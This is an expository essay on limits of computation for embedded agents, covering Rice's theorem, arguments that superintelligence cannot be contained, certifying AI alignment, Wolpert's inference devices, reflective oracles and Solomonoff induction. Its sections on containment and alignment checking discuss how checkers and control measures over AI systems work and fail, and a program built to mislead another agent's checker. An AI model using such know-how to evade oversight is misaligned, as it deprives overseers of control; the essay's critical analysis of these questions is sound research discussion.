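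Both replies are correct. The theorem establishes that for every A there is some B that A fails to judge correctly. The post's argument depends on a different claim, that every A fails on the particular B in question. Valmari's argument about improving checkers shows that this claim is false for every B, because some A gives the right answer, though perhaps only because someone stored that answer in it. A real agent needs good reasons for its answer, and whether it can find them depends on how B's code is written.

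It is also unclear whether "uses a certain decision theory" is a semantic property, because the theorem only covers differences that appear in a program's outputs. Two agents could reason differently and still choose the same action in every situation. "Pays when someone threatens it" is a better example of a semantic property because it describes what the program does.

B's designer can affect how hard B is to read. A designer who wants other agents to trust B can keep the code simple, or write it in a language like Coq and attach a proof that B keeps its promises. A designer who wants to mislead A, and who has a copy of A's code, can build B like the program D in the halting proof, so that it does the opposite of what A predicts. A's best response may be to output "unknown" and refuse to deal with B, as a bank might refuse to lend to someone who will not show it any accounts. (Predicting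 oneself is subject to further limits, such as those that David Wolpert has proved.)

### Whether anyone can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, received a lot of press attention in 2021. It argues that no procedure can guarantee that a superintelligent AI system will never do harm. The first part of the argument resembles the proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose a program runs another program, P, and then carries out a harmful action. It does harm only if P halts, so a checker that could detect harmful programs could solve the halting problem.

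This shows that no checker works for every program. To reach their conclusion about a single system, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program as part of its own operation. Guaranteeing the machine's safety would then require guaranteeing the safety of arbitrary programs.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes this conclusion. It points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, and often prove things about them. It compares the argument to the claim that nobody can prove Pythagoras' theorem because no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. It also rejects the added assumption, because engineers could design an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, and a system that ran them indiscriminately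 would hardly count as superintelligent.

The added assumption does support a limited conclusion. If a fixed machine will run any program it receives, no checker can determine, for every program, whether running it will make the machine do harm. The undecidable question concerns all the inputs to one machine. But containment only requires that the harm never happens, and the machine's designers may be able to ensure this without predicting what each program will do. A web browser, for example, runs whatever scripts a website sends it, and no checker can predict what every script will do. Its designers protect the user's files by giving scripts no command that deletes them. A bug might still let a script delete files, but that would be a fault in a particular browser and would not follow from Rice's theorem.

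Such protection is harder to design if the machine could do harm by giving persuasive advice, because nobody can list all the harmful outputs in advance. CSER also accepts that an AI system may be too complex to predict in practice, even if its behaviour is predictable in principle. But its claim that engineers almost never have to consider whether a program will halt may be too optimistic, since the Goldbach program is only a few lines long and nobody knows whether it halts.

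### Certifying that a system is aligned

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the objectives its designers intend. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has expressed these objectives as a program, the judge, which takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every AI system whether the judge would accept all of that system's outputs. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from components and operations with proven properties rather than try to align an arbitrary system afterwards.

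Melo and colleagues describe a simple design of this kind. The system computes an output and passes it to the judge. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a fallback output that the judge is known to accept. Every output is acceptable by the judge's standard, as long as the system and the judge always halt. A standard neural network halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. An agent that runs such a network in a loop may never halt, so they add a counter that stops it after a set number of rounds.

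The design works, but whoever writes the judge must do the hardest part. Rice's theorem also does not support Melo and colleagues' preference for building systems this way. It rules out a checker for arbitrary systems, but a developer with a trained network has one particular system and may be able to prove something about it after training. Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. The example in Coq shows that this is true only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. A checker can then try all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits, which is about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ inputs for a message of 100 characters at eight bits each.

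Two papers from 2026 combine Rice's theorem with results about how much time and evidence a checker needs. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers three requirements for a checker.

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal argues that no checker can meet all three. For systems that can simulate any Turing machine, this follows from Rice's theorem. She acknowledges that today's language models are not in this class, because they process a limited amount of text with limited numerical precision. For ordinary neural networks, she relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and others that checking certain properties is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that P is not equal to NP. If they are right, no method for checking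 these properties is both always right and always fast.

The NP-completeness result is a sounder basis for claims about real systems than Rice's theorem, but it is narrower. Agarwal states it for any non-trivial property, as in Rice's theorem, but some non-trivial properties of neural networks are easy to check. For example, running a network once shows whether its output is positive when every input is zero. The hard properties concern a very large number of inputs. NP-completeness also describes the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to check.

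Agarwal's second argument is that a fast checker can test only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system might behave like an aligned one on all of them. Her example is a system that outputs 1 when a number x between 0 and 1 is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If no test input falls between 0.04 and 0.06, the tests cannot distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. This argument holds for a checker that sees only outputs, but Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, which could read θ and compare it with 0.05. The argument therefore does not apply to methods that inspect a system's parameters. Her claim that no checker can meet all three requirements still follows from the first argument, if P is not equal to NP.

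Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. She trained it to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then applied a sound but approximate method to boxes of increasing size inside the square. The method certified boxes that covered up to 49% of the area and failed from 64% upwards. She takes this to confirm her theorem, but there are simpler explanations. The network was right on only 95% of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the square, in which case no sound method should certify all of it. An exact method would also be quick here. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the output is linear in each one, so a program only has to check the corners.

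Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting an AI system to finite machines does not solve the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The theorem holds because for each Turing machine one can write a sentence that is true in some finite structure if and only if the machine halts. Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that nobody can certify safety across all of them.

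He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite structure, although it may take far too long. Most developers need an answer for one computer or a few. Programmers can also prove some claims about every finite size, such as that a sorting program works on lists of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that finds such a proof for every true claim.

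Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own code. A fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and he asks whether a safety property will survive the change. He proves that, under certain conditions, no checker can answer this for every program. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status under the rule. He concludes that a checker can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

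That conclusion does not follow, as a small example shows. Let the safety property be "halts on every input", and let each new program begin by running its predecessor on the inputs 0 and 1. If both runs return the same number a, the new program returns a + 1, whatever its own input is. Otherwise it loops forever. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem. For example, it turns a program that returns its own input, and so always halts, into one that never does. But if the first program always returns 0, the second always returns 1, the third always returns 2, and so on. The system never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version halts on every input. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but a developer only needs a proof for the one the system starts with.

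Finally, he argues that a second AI system could not certify the first, because a supervisor powerful enough to do so would need a supervisor of its own. This may be true if the supervisor has to predict the first system's behaviour unaided, but not if the first system has to supply a proof that its next version is safe, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and a short, fixed program can do it.

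### Learning about a program without running it

Rice's theorem is about programs and has no bearing on whether the laws of the world are computable. It holds both in the Game of Life, whose law a laptop can run, and in the world of the lamp that lights up for halting programs, whose law no program can compute. An agent in either world could still learn a great deal about most of the programs it deals with.

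Rice's theorem also does not show that the only way to find out what a program does is to run it, though people sometimes read it that way. The Rice–Shapiro theorem supports a version of this claim for a checker that has to handle every program, because any semantic property that such a checker can confirm, it could also confirm by running the program on enough inputs. But the claim is false for particular programs. No real computer could finish running a program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and then stops, but anyone who reads the code can see that it would halt. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time returns n(n + 1)/2, and an agent that recognises this can work out the result for n = 10¹⁰⁰ in a few steps. An agent can also tell from the code that a program whose only instruction is to go back to the start never halts, which it could not find out by just running the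 program and waiting.

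## Predictors that are part of the world they predict

The limit on a predictor that is part of the world it predicts applies even when that world has only a few possible states, whereas Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many programs.

Suppose a machine must forecast at 11 o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon, by displaying "on" or "off". An engineer has connected the lamp to the display so that its state at noon will be the opposite of the one displayed. The machine can make only these two forecasts and either would be wrong, so a faster processor, finer measurements or a halting oracle would not help.

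The contrary lamp does the opposite of what is forecast, like the program D in the halting proof, but here nothing is infinite or hard to compute. A second machine can read the display at 11 and correctly forecast the opposite of what it shows. Even the first machine could print the right answer on a slip of paper, as long as the lamp responds only to the display.

The failed forecast also need not lead to a bad decision. If the machine's owner wants the lamp on at noon, the machine only has to display "off". To choose between two displays, an agent needs to know what would follow from each, which is easy here, but it does not need to forecast its own choice.

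### Inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that a limit of this kind applies to any physical system that predicts, observes or remembers. The clearest version is in Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. Let U be the set of all histories that the world's laws allow, where each history u covers all of space and time. An inference device is part of the world, so u determines everything about it. Two functions of u describe the device.

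- The setup X(u) is how the device is configured, including the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion Y(u) is its answer, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

Let Γ(u) be the fact in question, such as whether the sky at noon is cloudy or clear. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

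Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

To infer the state of the sky, a device therefore needs one setup that always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and one that always gives the right answer to "Will it be clear?"

No device can infer its own conclusion. If Γ is Y, one of the questions the device must answer is "Will your answer be no?" To answer correctly, it would need a setup in which Y(u) = 1 exactly when Y(u) = −1, which is impossible. So every device has at least one yes/no fact that it cannot infer. In the contrary lamp example, that fact is outside the device, where anyone can see it.

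The proof uses no laws of physics. Wolpert points out that it holds even in a finite world without chaos, and even for devices that can compute more than a Turing machine or send signals faster than light. It also applies to people, and his earlier paper *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* adds that it would still apply to them if Penrose were right that quantum gravity gives human brains extraordinary computational powers.

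The definition of inferring is loose. A device could count as inferring the answer to "Will it be clear?" through a setup that is possible only on cloudy days and always gives the answer "no". This looseness makes the theorem stronger, because a device cannot infer its own conclusion even under this definition. It also means that a device that infers a fact in this sense may have little skill at predicting it.

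Wolpert presents the theorem as a reply to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future. No such intellect inside the world can announce all its forecasts correctly. Adding more intellects to cover its failures does not help, because the whole team counts as one device. The theorem does not apply to an intellect outside the world, and Wolpert claims that Laplace was wrong only "in a limited sense".

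The theorem guarantees that a device will fail on at least one question, but the device could still forecast every eclipse, tide and storm correctly and fail only on questions tied to its own answers. *Part I* describes its result as a proof that no computer can predict the future faster than it occurs, which is misleading out of context, since astronomers compute eclipses centuries ahead. Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* states more exactly that no computer can predict the future of every physical system outside itself faster than it occurs.

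### Two devices that predict each other

A computer can have trouble predicting a system outside itself if that system is also a predictor. Suppose Bob must answer "Will Alice say yes?" while Alice must answer "Will Bob say no?" Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ. Exactly one of them is therefore right whatever they answer, so over repeated rounds their error rates add up to 100%.

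Wolpert's second theorem generalises this example. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other's conclusions. If they could, the first would have a setup that guaranteed Y₁ = Y₂, and the second would have one that guaranteed Y₂ = −Y₁. Some history would contain both setups, and in that history Y₁ would equal −Y₁.

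One of the two devices may still infer the other, and they may even infer each other if their setups are linked. Suppose Bob and Alice always get the same question. If it is "Will the other say yes?", both are right when they both say yes. If it is "Will the other say no?", both are right when one says yes and the other no. The theorem therefore applies to agents who can choose their questions independently, such as two rival traders, and it does not determine how often their questions will clash.

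### Why a memory cannot hold a complete record of its world

Counting also limits embedded predictors. Suppose a computer's memory holds M bits and the rest of the world holds E bits, which can take any values regardless of what the memory contains. The world then has 2ᴹ⁺ᴱ possible states, while the memory has only 2ᴹ. Some different states of the world must therefore have the same memory contents, so the memory cannot record the world's present state in full. A one-terabyte drive holds 8 × 10¹² bits, or about one bit for every three billion molecules in a litre of air.

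The argument assumes that the rest of the world can vary independently of the memory. If a world's laws made everything outside the memory an exact copy of it, the memory would fully describe that world in coded form.

A program can nevertheless produce a complete copy of its own text. Similarly, a sentence can tell a reader how to reproduce it: Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". If the reader takes "this phrase" to mean the quoted words, following the instruction produces the whole sentence again. The quotation is shorter than the sentence, but the reader writes it twice. Programs that print their own text, called quines, work in the same way.

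The general result is the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable function Q(x, y), even one undefined for some inputs, there is a program e that returns Q(x, e) on input x. A programmer can therefore write e as if it already had access to its own finished text.

1. For any program t, let S(t) be the program that takes an input x and runs t on the pair (t, x). A simple procedure converts the text of t into the text of S(t).
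2. Let k be the program that takes a pair (t, x) and computes Q(x, S(t)).
3. Let e be S(k). On input x, e runs k on (k, x), which gives Q(x, S(k)), and this is Q(x, e).

Choosing Q(x, y) = y gives a quine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the theorem to derive John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a pattern in a cellular automaton that builds a copy of itself. Neither example breaks the limit on memory. A quine writes its copy in empty space, so when it finishes, the memory contains both the program and the copy, but the copy describes only the program.

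Kleene's theorem lets the machine's program obtain its own text, but this does not help it predict the contrary lamp. If the program simulated itself to find out what it will display, the simulated program would also start a simulation of itself, and so on without end, so the display would stay blank.

### A world that simulates itself

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2025) uses Kleene's theorem to ask whether we could be living in a simulation that we ourselves are running.

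- Time passes in discrete steps, and the world consists of a computer and an environment with finitely many states.
- The law is deterministic, and a program can compute the state of the world after any number of steps from its starting state. This is Wolpert's version of the physical Church-Turing thesis.
- The computer can run any program, and its memory can grow as needed.

He does not claim that our universe meets these conditions, and what he calls a universe may be a coarse description of part of one.

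In such a world, for any number of steps T, there is a program that outputs the complete state of the world at step T, including the computer's own state. To find it, let Q(w, y) be the state of the world at step T if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program y. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program n that outputs Q(w, n) when given w. If we load n into the computer, Q(w, n) is the actual state of the world at step T, so the program's output is correct.

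A program that computes the state of the whole world at step T, including its own memory, always produces its output after step T. If the output arrived by then, the memory at step T would have to contain a complete record of itself and of the environment, and Wolpert shows that such a record would have to be longer than itself. The program can therefore only reconstruct a past state of the whole world, not forecast a future one.

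In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer stores w and then only counts to T. Its own state at step T is easy to describe because it contains just w, the number T and a few internal settings. After step T, the computer calculates the environment's state at that step and adds this to its memory, which then matches the full state of the world at step T. Wolpert calls this a mild form of "cheating", which seems fair, since the computer can describe itself so easily only because it did nothing but count. In another of his examples, the computer simulates the environment throughout, but its results still lag behind events.

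*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that no computer can simulate its own universe from within, because the simulated universe would contain a computer running another simulation, and so on. This is a good objection to a simulation that has to keep pace with the world. If the simulation can lag behind, the series need not be infinite, because the program only has to reproduce the first T steps of the computer's run and can take longer than T steps to do so.

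The need for memory that can grow is a more serious restriction. A memory of fixed size has no room for a bit-by-bit record of both itself and the environment, however long the computer runs. Wolpert also sets aside the physical resources, such as energy, that a computer needs. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) argues from the link between information and energy that these requirements make it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation.

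### What a simulated observer could find out

If a world did simulate itself, its inhabitants would exist both outside the computer and inside the simulation. Wolpert argues that no experiment could tell them which version they were, because both versions would go through the same states and get the same result from every test. This follows from his requirement that the simulation be exact. If the people running it rounded some numbers or intervened, the inhabitants might notice.

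He then uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can determine, for every program that might describe a universe, whether that universe can simulate itself. Nor can any program determine in every case whether one universe can simulate another. He infers from such results that we can never rule out that our universe is simulating itself accurately up to some future time and inaccurately after that.

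That last step does not follow from Rice's theorem, because physicists might still be able to prove something about the laws of their own universe. Wolpert's proof for universes that a given universe can simulate is also less informative than it looks. Rice's theorem requires examples of programs that lack the property, and his examples are programs that fail to halt on some inputs and so do not describe a universe. Part of the difficulty is therefore telling which programs describe universes. The questions may well remain undecidable among programs that do describe universes, as similar questions about Coq functions are, but that needs a separate proof.

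*A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) says that a simulated artificial intelligence cannot compute certain facts about how it is being simulated. It also conjectures that proving our universe is a simulation is an undecidable problem. Whether our universe is a simulation is a single yes-or-no question, so it cannot be undecidable in the usual sense. The conjecture would have to mean that no proof exists from some specified set of axioms.

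### Forecasting with probabilities

An embedded predictor might avoid some of these contradictions by giving probabilities. Whether this works depends on how the world responds to the forecast. Suppose a published forecast of a traffic jam keeps some drivers at home, so that when the published probability is p, the actual chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.6p. If the forecaster publishes 0.5625, the actual chance is also 0.5625. A correct forecast like this always exists if the actual chance varies continuously with p. The actual chance cannot be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1.

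A lamp with a sharp threshold has no such forecast. If it is on whenever the machine displays a probability below 1/2 and off otherwise, its chance of being on is always 0 or 1 and never equals the displayed number. Displaying 1/2 keeps the squared error down to 1/4, the lowest possible, but the lamp is then certain to be off. (Hilary Putnam used a similar construction against predictors that learn from experience.)

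Another way out is to randomise the display. If the machine tosses a fair coin to choose between "on" and "off", the original contrary lamp still falsifies every display. But it would be correct to say the day before that the lamp has a 50% chance of being on, because the lamp does not respond to that statement.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness to let programs reason about each other without contradiction. The programs can toss coins and query an oracle O about whether some program M, which may itself query O, returns 1 with probability greater than p. If M halts with an output of 0 or 1 with probability 1, a reflective oracle must obey three rules.

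| Probability that M returns 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Always "yes" |
| Less than p | Always "no" |
| Equal to p | Either, possibly at random |

A program M can query an oracle about whether M itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", M would always return 0, so the correct answer would be "no". If the oracle always answered "no", M would always return 1, so the correct answer would be "yes". But if the oracle answers "yes" with probability 1/2, M returns 1 with probability 1/2, and the rules permit a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys the rules for all such programs at once.

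Their main application is to games. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. If the players are ordinary programs that can read each other's code, and each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle does not solve this, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that also use the oracle.

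With a reflective oracle, each player can ask one question to find out which of its two actions has the higher expected payoff. The first player in effect asks whether the second will choose heads with probability greater than 1/2, and the second asks whether the first will choose tails with probability greater than 1/2. The only consistent solution is for each to choose heads with probability 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle produces it.

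Each player assigns the correct probabilities to the other's choices, but neither can guess correctly more than half the time. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem about two devices, which rules out only a guarantee of correct answers.

However, no program can serve as a full reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. If one could, another program could calculate, to any accuracy, the probability q that the oracle would answer "yes" to a given question. By Kleene's theorem, we could then write a program M that calculates q for the question "Does M return 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" M refines its estimate of q until it confirms either that q is below 2/3, in which case it returns 1, or that q is above 1/3, in which case it returns 0. It can always confirm at least one of these, for the same reason that the thermostat can always report one of its two overlapping ranges. If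 M returns 1, the rules require q to be 1, which contradicts q being below 2/3. If M returns 0, they require q to be 0, which contradicts q being above 1/3.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can produce estimates that converge to the answers of at least one reflective oracle, though no program can calculate in every case how close the estimates are.

An ordinary computer can find suitable oracle answers for a finite group of programs if they call the oracle only about each other and each makes at most a fixed number of calls. Fallenstein and colleagues convert n questions to the oracle, where answering each involves at most B further calls, into a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium of this game supplies suitable answers. Matching Pennies has two questions with two calls each, so its game has ten players. Finding an equilibrium can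 take a very long time in large games, and there may be more than one. For example, two drivers choosing a side of the road have one equilibrium where both choose the left and another where both choose the right. If each driver's computer finds an equilibrium separately, both computers must also find the same one.

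## Learning in a world that no program generates

An agent seldom knows the law of its world in advance, so it has to learn from observations. A digital agent can only consider hypotheses that are programs. If a non-computable process such as the halting lamp produces the observations, the true law is not among those hypotheses. Solomonoff induction, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is the best-known method of learning with all programs at once. Its most useful guarantee does not assume a computable world, though some of its other guarantees do.

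### A mixture of all programs

Suppose the observations are a sequence of binary digits. A forecaster ν assigns each finite string x a probability ν(x) that the sequence starts with x. Its probability that the next digit is 1 is then ν(x1)/ν(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, in a language where every program marks its own end. Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted sum over all such forecasters:

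M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

A forecaster with a 20-bit program gets a weight of about one millionth. The weights add up to at most 1, because each is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses would produce that forecaster's program.

No program can list all and only the forecasters that always give an answer, so the sum also has to include some that give none after certain strings. M(x0) and M(x1) therefore add up to less than M(x), as if the sequence might end after x. A normalised version of M rescales the two predictions so that they add up to 1.

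No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

This bound is easier to interpret in terms of log loss. A forecaster that gave probability q to the digit that appeared loses −log₂ q bits, which is 0 bits if it was certain, 1 bit if q was 1/2 and 2 bits if q was 1/4. Its losses over a whole string x add up to −log₂ ν(x). Taking logarithms of the bound gives

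loss of M on x ≤ loss of ν on x + K(ν).

For example, if a weather forecaster's program is 8,000 bits long, M's total loss is at most 8,000 bits more than the forecaster's, however long the record is. Over a million observations, that is at most 0.008 bits per observation. The normalised version keeps this guarantee because normalising never lowers the probability of any string, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

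The derivation makes no assumption about where x comes from, so the bound holds for every sequence, including one from a non-computable source. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, by contrast, requires that a computable probability law generate the sequence. M's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that when a k-bit program generates every digit, the probabilities M gives to the wrong digits add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

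### Programs as methods of prediction

We can treat each hypothesis in Solomonoff induction as a method of prediction, a rule for turning past observations into probabilities for the next one. The loss bound then compares M with every method that a program can carry out, whether or not any of them describes the world correctly. A common objection is that Solomonoff induction assigns probability 1 to the world being computable, since all its hypotheses are programs. This objection assumes that each hypothesis is a possible world.

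On this reading, the argument for Solomonoff induction relies on the original Church-Turing thesis, which concerns the rules a person can follow, and not on the physical thesis. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) similarly distinguishes reliability, or converging to the truth, from optimality, or doing about as well as any available method. Only reliability requires the world to be computable. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to statisticians' computability restrictions.

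Sterkenburg adds that M does not always converge to the right answers on a sequence when some computable forecaster does, although it arguably should. M can gain a little on the forecaster over a long stretch, lose that gain in one poor prediction, and repeat this forever while its total loss stays within the bound.

The halting lamp shows how well M can do in a world with a non-computable law. M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A program can print the lamp's first n states given only n and h, the number of seconds in which the lamp was on. It runs the first n entries on the list until h of them have halted, and the rest never will. For a million seconds, n and h take at most about 40 bits each, so M's total loss is at most about 80 bits plus a constant. Every wrong guess adds at least one bit to that loss,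 so M makes at most about 80 wrong guesses in a million, plus a constant. M can do this only because it is non-computable. An agent that runs programs cannot do the same, because it cannot find h before the lamp has shown its states.

### An orb that displays Ω

Even M can do little with a sequence based on Gregory Chaitin's constant Ω. In a language where programs mark their own ends, Ω is the probability that a program chosen by fair coin tosses halts:

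Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. To use them, we keep a running total as in Specker's sequence, but add 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p halts. Once the total reaches the number that the n digits represent, no other program of up to n bits can halt, because it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω.

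This also shows why nobody can compress the digits. From the first n digits, a program can find every halting program of up to n bits, collect their outputs, and print a string that is not among them. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string, so any program that prints the first n digits must be at least n bits long, minus a constant.

Suppose an astronomer finds an orb that flashes the binary digits of Ω, one per second. A computable forecaster that gave the first n digits a probability far above 2⁻ⁿ could be used to compress them, but the digits of Ω are incompressible. Every computable forecaster therefore loses about one bit per digit, as it would on fair coin tosses. If the astronomer has calculated the first 20 digits and the orb matches them, this is good evidence that the orb displays Ω, since random digits would match with a probability of about one in a million. But the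 match doesn't help the astronomer forecast digit 21. M does equally badly, and its total loss exceeds the astronomer's by at most a constant.

The orb might still help to predict other things. For example, a second orb might repeat each flash of the first. A forecaster that gives each flash of the first orb probability 1/2 and then predicts that the second will match it loses 1,000 bits over 1,000 pairs. A forecaster that treats all the flashes as coin tosses loses 2,000. If the matching forecaster's program is 100 bits long, M loses at most 1,100 bits.

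Solomonoff induction need not treat the match as a coincidence, even though no program generates what the orbs display, because the matching forecaster is a short program that uses the first orb without predicting it. Another program could similarly treat the flashes as coin tosses but use them to forecast which theorems mathematicians will prove. The practical benefit would be small. The halting box displays its answer within a minute, whereas the time for the running total to catch up with n digits of Ω grows faster than any computable function of n.

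Another objection is that M's guarantee is only relative to other computable methods. If they are all useless, as with the orb's next flash, so is M. This is true, but a person who also follows rules has no advantage over M. If Penrose is right and people have insights that no program can reproduce, M can still benefit from them when a person announces her forecasts in advance, because "use the probability she announced" is a short program.

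The mixture M includes forecasters that combine a simple law with an allowance for noise. This addresses another worry some critics have, that M overfits because a program that prints past observations exactly has to reproduce the noise in them. A forecaster whose program is 100 bits longer than another's starts with a lower weight, but if it saves 0.1 bits per observation, it makes up the difference after 1,000 observations.

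Another complaint is that no forecaster in the mixture expresses the theory that the orb displays Ω, although the astronomer can state it. This doesn't harm predictions of observations, but it is a limitation for someone who wants to know what exists, or for an agent whose goals concern things it will never observe.

### Patterns inside an arbitrary sequence

The bound on total loss does not quite show that M learns to predict the second orb, because M might in principle lose on the second orb's flashes what it gains on the first's. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied this problem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), using sequences in which each digit in an even position repeats the one before it and the digits in odd positions are arbitrary, so the even-position digits are easy for a person to learn to predict.

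The theorem concerns a computable rule that, after each string, either predicts the next digit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all are correct, the probabilities that the normalised version of M gives to the predicted digits converge to 1. The other digits can be arbitrary, including digits of Ω, so the theorem covers the two orbs.

The proof uses the programs whose output contradicts the rule at some point. If we cut off each program's output at its first contradiction, it prints one finite string and stops. The programs that print a given string x and stop have a total weight of about 2^(−K(x)). As the sequence gets longer, this weight becomes negligible compared with M(x), so the wrong digit's share of the probability tends to 0.

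Without normalisation, M can fail even on repeated digits. Lattimore and colleagues construct a string by repeatedly adding the digit to which M gives the lower probability, stopping when both continuations have very little weight. The construction has a short description, so M gives the string a fairly high probability and assigns nearly all of it to the string ending there. Joining such strings and repeating each digit gives a sequence on which M's probabilities for the repeats, which fall in the even positions, do not converge to 1. M still ranks the two digits in the same order as the normalised version does, so an agent that only picks the likelier digit loses nothing, but one that bets according to M's probabilities will bet too little.

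The 2011 theorem depended on a result known only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a published proof, and they supply a different argument that also shows how fast the errors shrink, where an error is the probability that normalised M gives to the wrong digit.

| What a k-bit program determines | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every digit | At most k ln 2 plus a constant | Bounded |
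| Some of the digits | Can grow without limit, but slowly | At most of order k⁴ × 2²ᵏ |
| Labels for arbitrary inputs, within a fixed time limit | Can grow without limit, but slowly | At most of order k³(log k)⁴ |

The last row describes a common task in machine learning, such as labelling films as black-and-white or colour. The rule for the labels is fairly simple, but nobody could write down a realistic probability law for films. The bound in the middle row is too weak to be useful in practice, since 2²ᵏ is about 10⁶⁰ when k is 100. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether it can be improved to a polynomial. Lattimore and colleagues also left open what happens when the pattern involves chance, as when an even digit matches its neighbour 90% of the time.

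### No program predicts every computable sequence

All these guarantees apply to a method that no program can carry out. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more forecasters for longer and longer, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is. Predictions are harder still to approximate because they are ratios of values of M, and an approximation to a ratio can rise and fall as it converges.

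This problem affects every universal method of prediction. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable forecaster converges to the right answers on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg's short version of the proof builds a sequence against any given computable forecaster p. Each step calculates p's probabilities for the next digit and picks a digit to which p gave at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because p is, but p loses at least one bit on every digit, while a forecaster that runs the same construction loses nothing.

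For example, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of a 1 as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h ones in n digits. The estimate starts at 1/2, and we break ties with 0, so the first digit is 0. The estimate then falls to 1/3, so the next digit is 1, the less likely one, which brings the estimate back to 1/2. Continuing this way produces 010101…, a pattern that Laplace's rule never learns.

The contrary lamp reacts to a machine's displayed forecast, but Putnam's sequence would be the same if nobody ever ran the forecaster. A given digital agent can therefore fail at prediction even in a computable world. But each sequence of this kind is constructed to make one particular forecaster fail, and the proof gives no reason to think that an agent is likely to encounter the sequence constructed against it.

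Costa (2013), in *Incomputability at the foundations of physics*, discusses a similar limit for learners that must eventually settle on one correct program for a law. One class of laws consists of computable functions that are 0 for all but finitely many inputs. A program can learn such a law by listing the exceptions it has seen and guessing 0 elsewhere. Another class consists of functions whose first value is the code of a program for the whole function, and a program can learn these by reading that value. But no single program can learn every law in the two classes combined.

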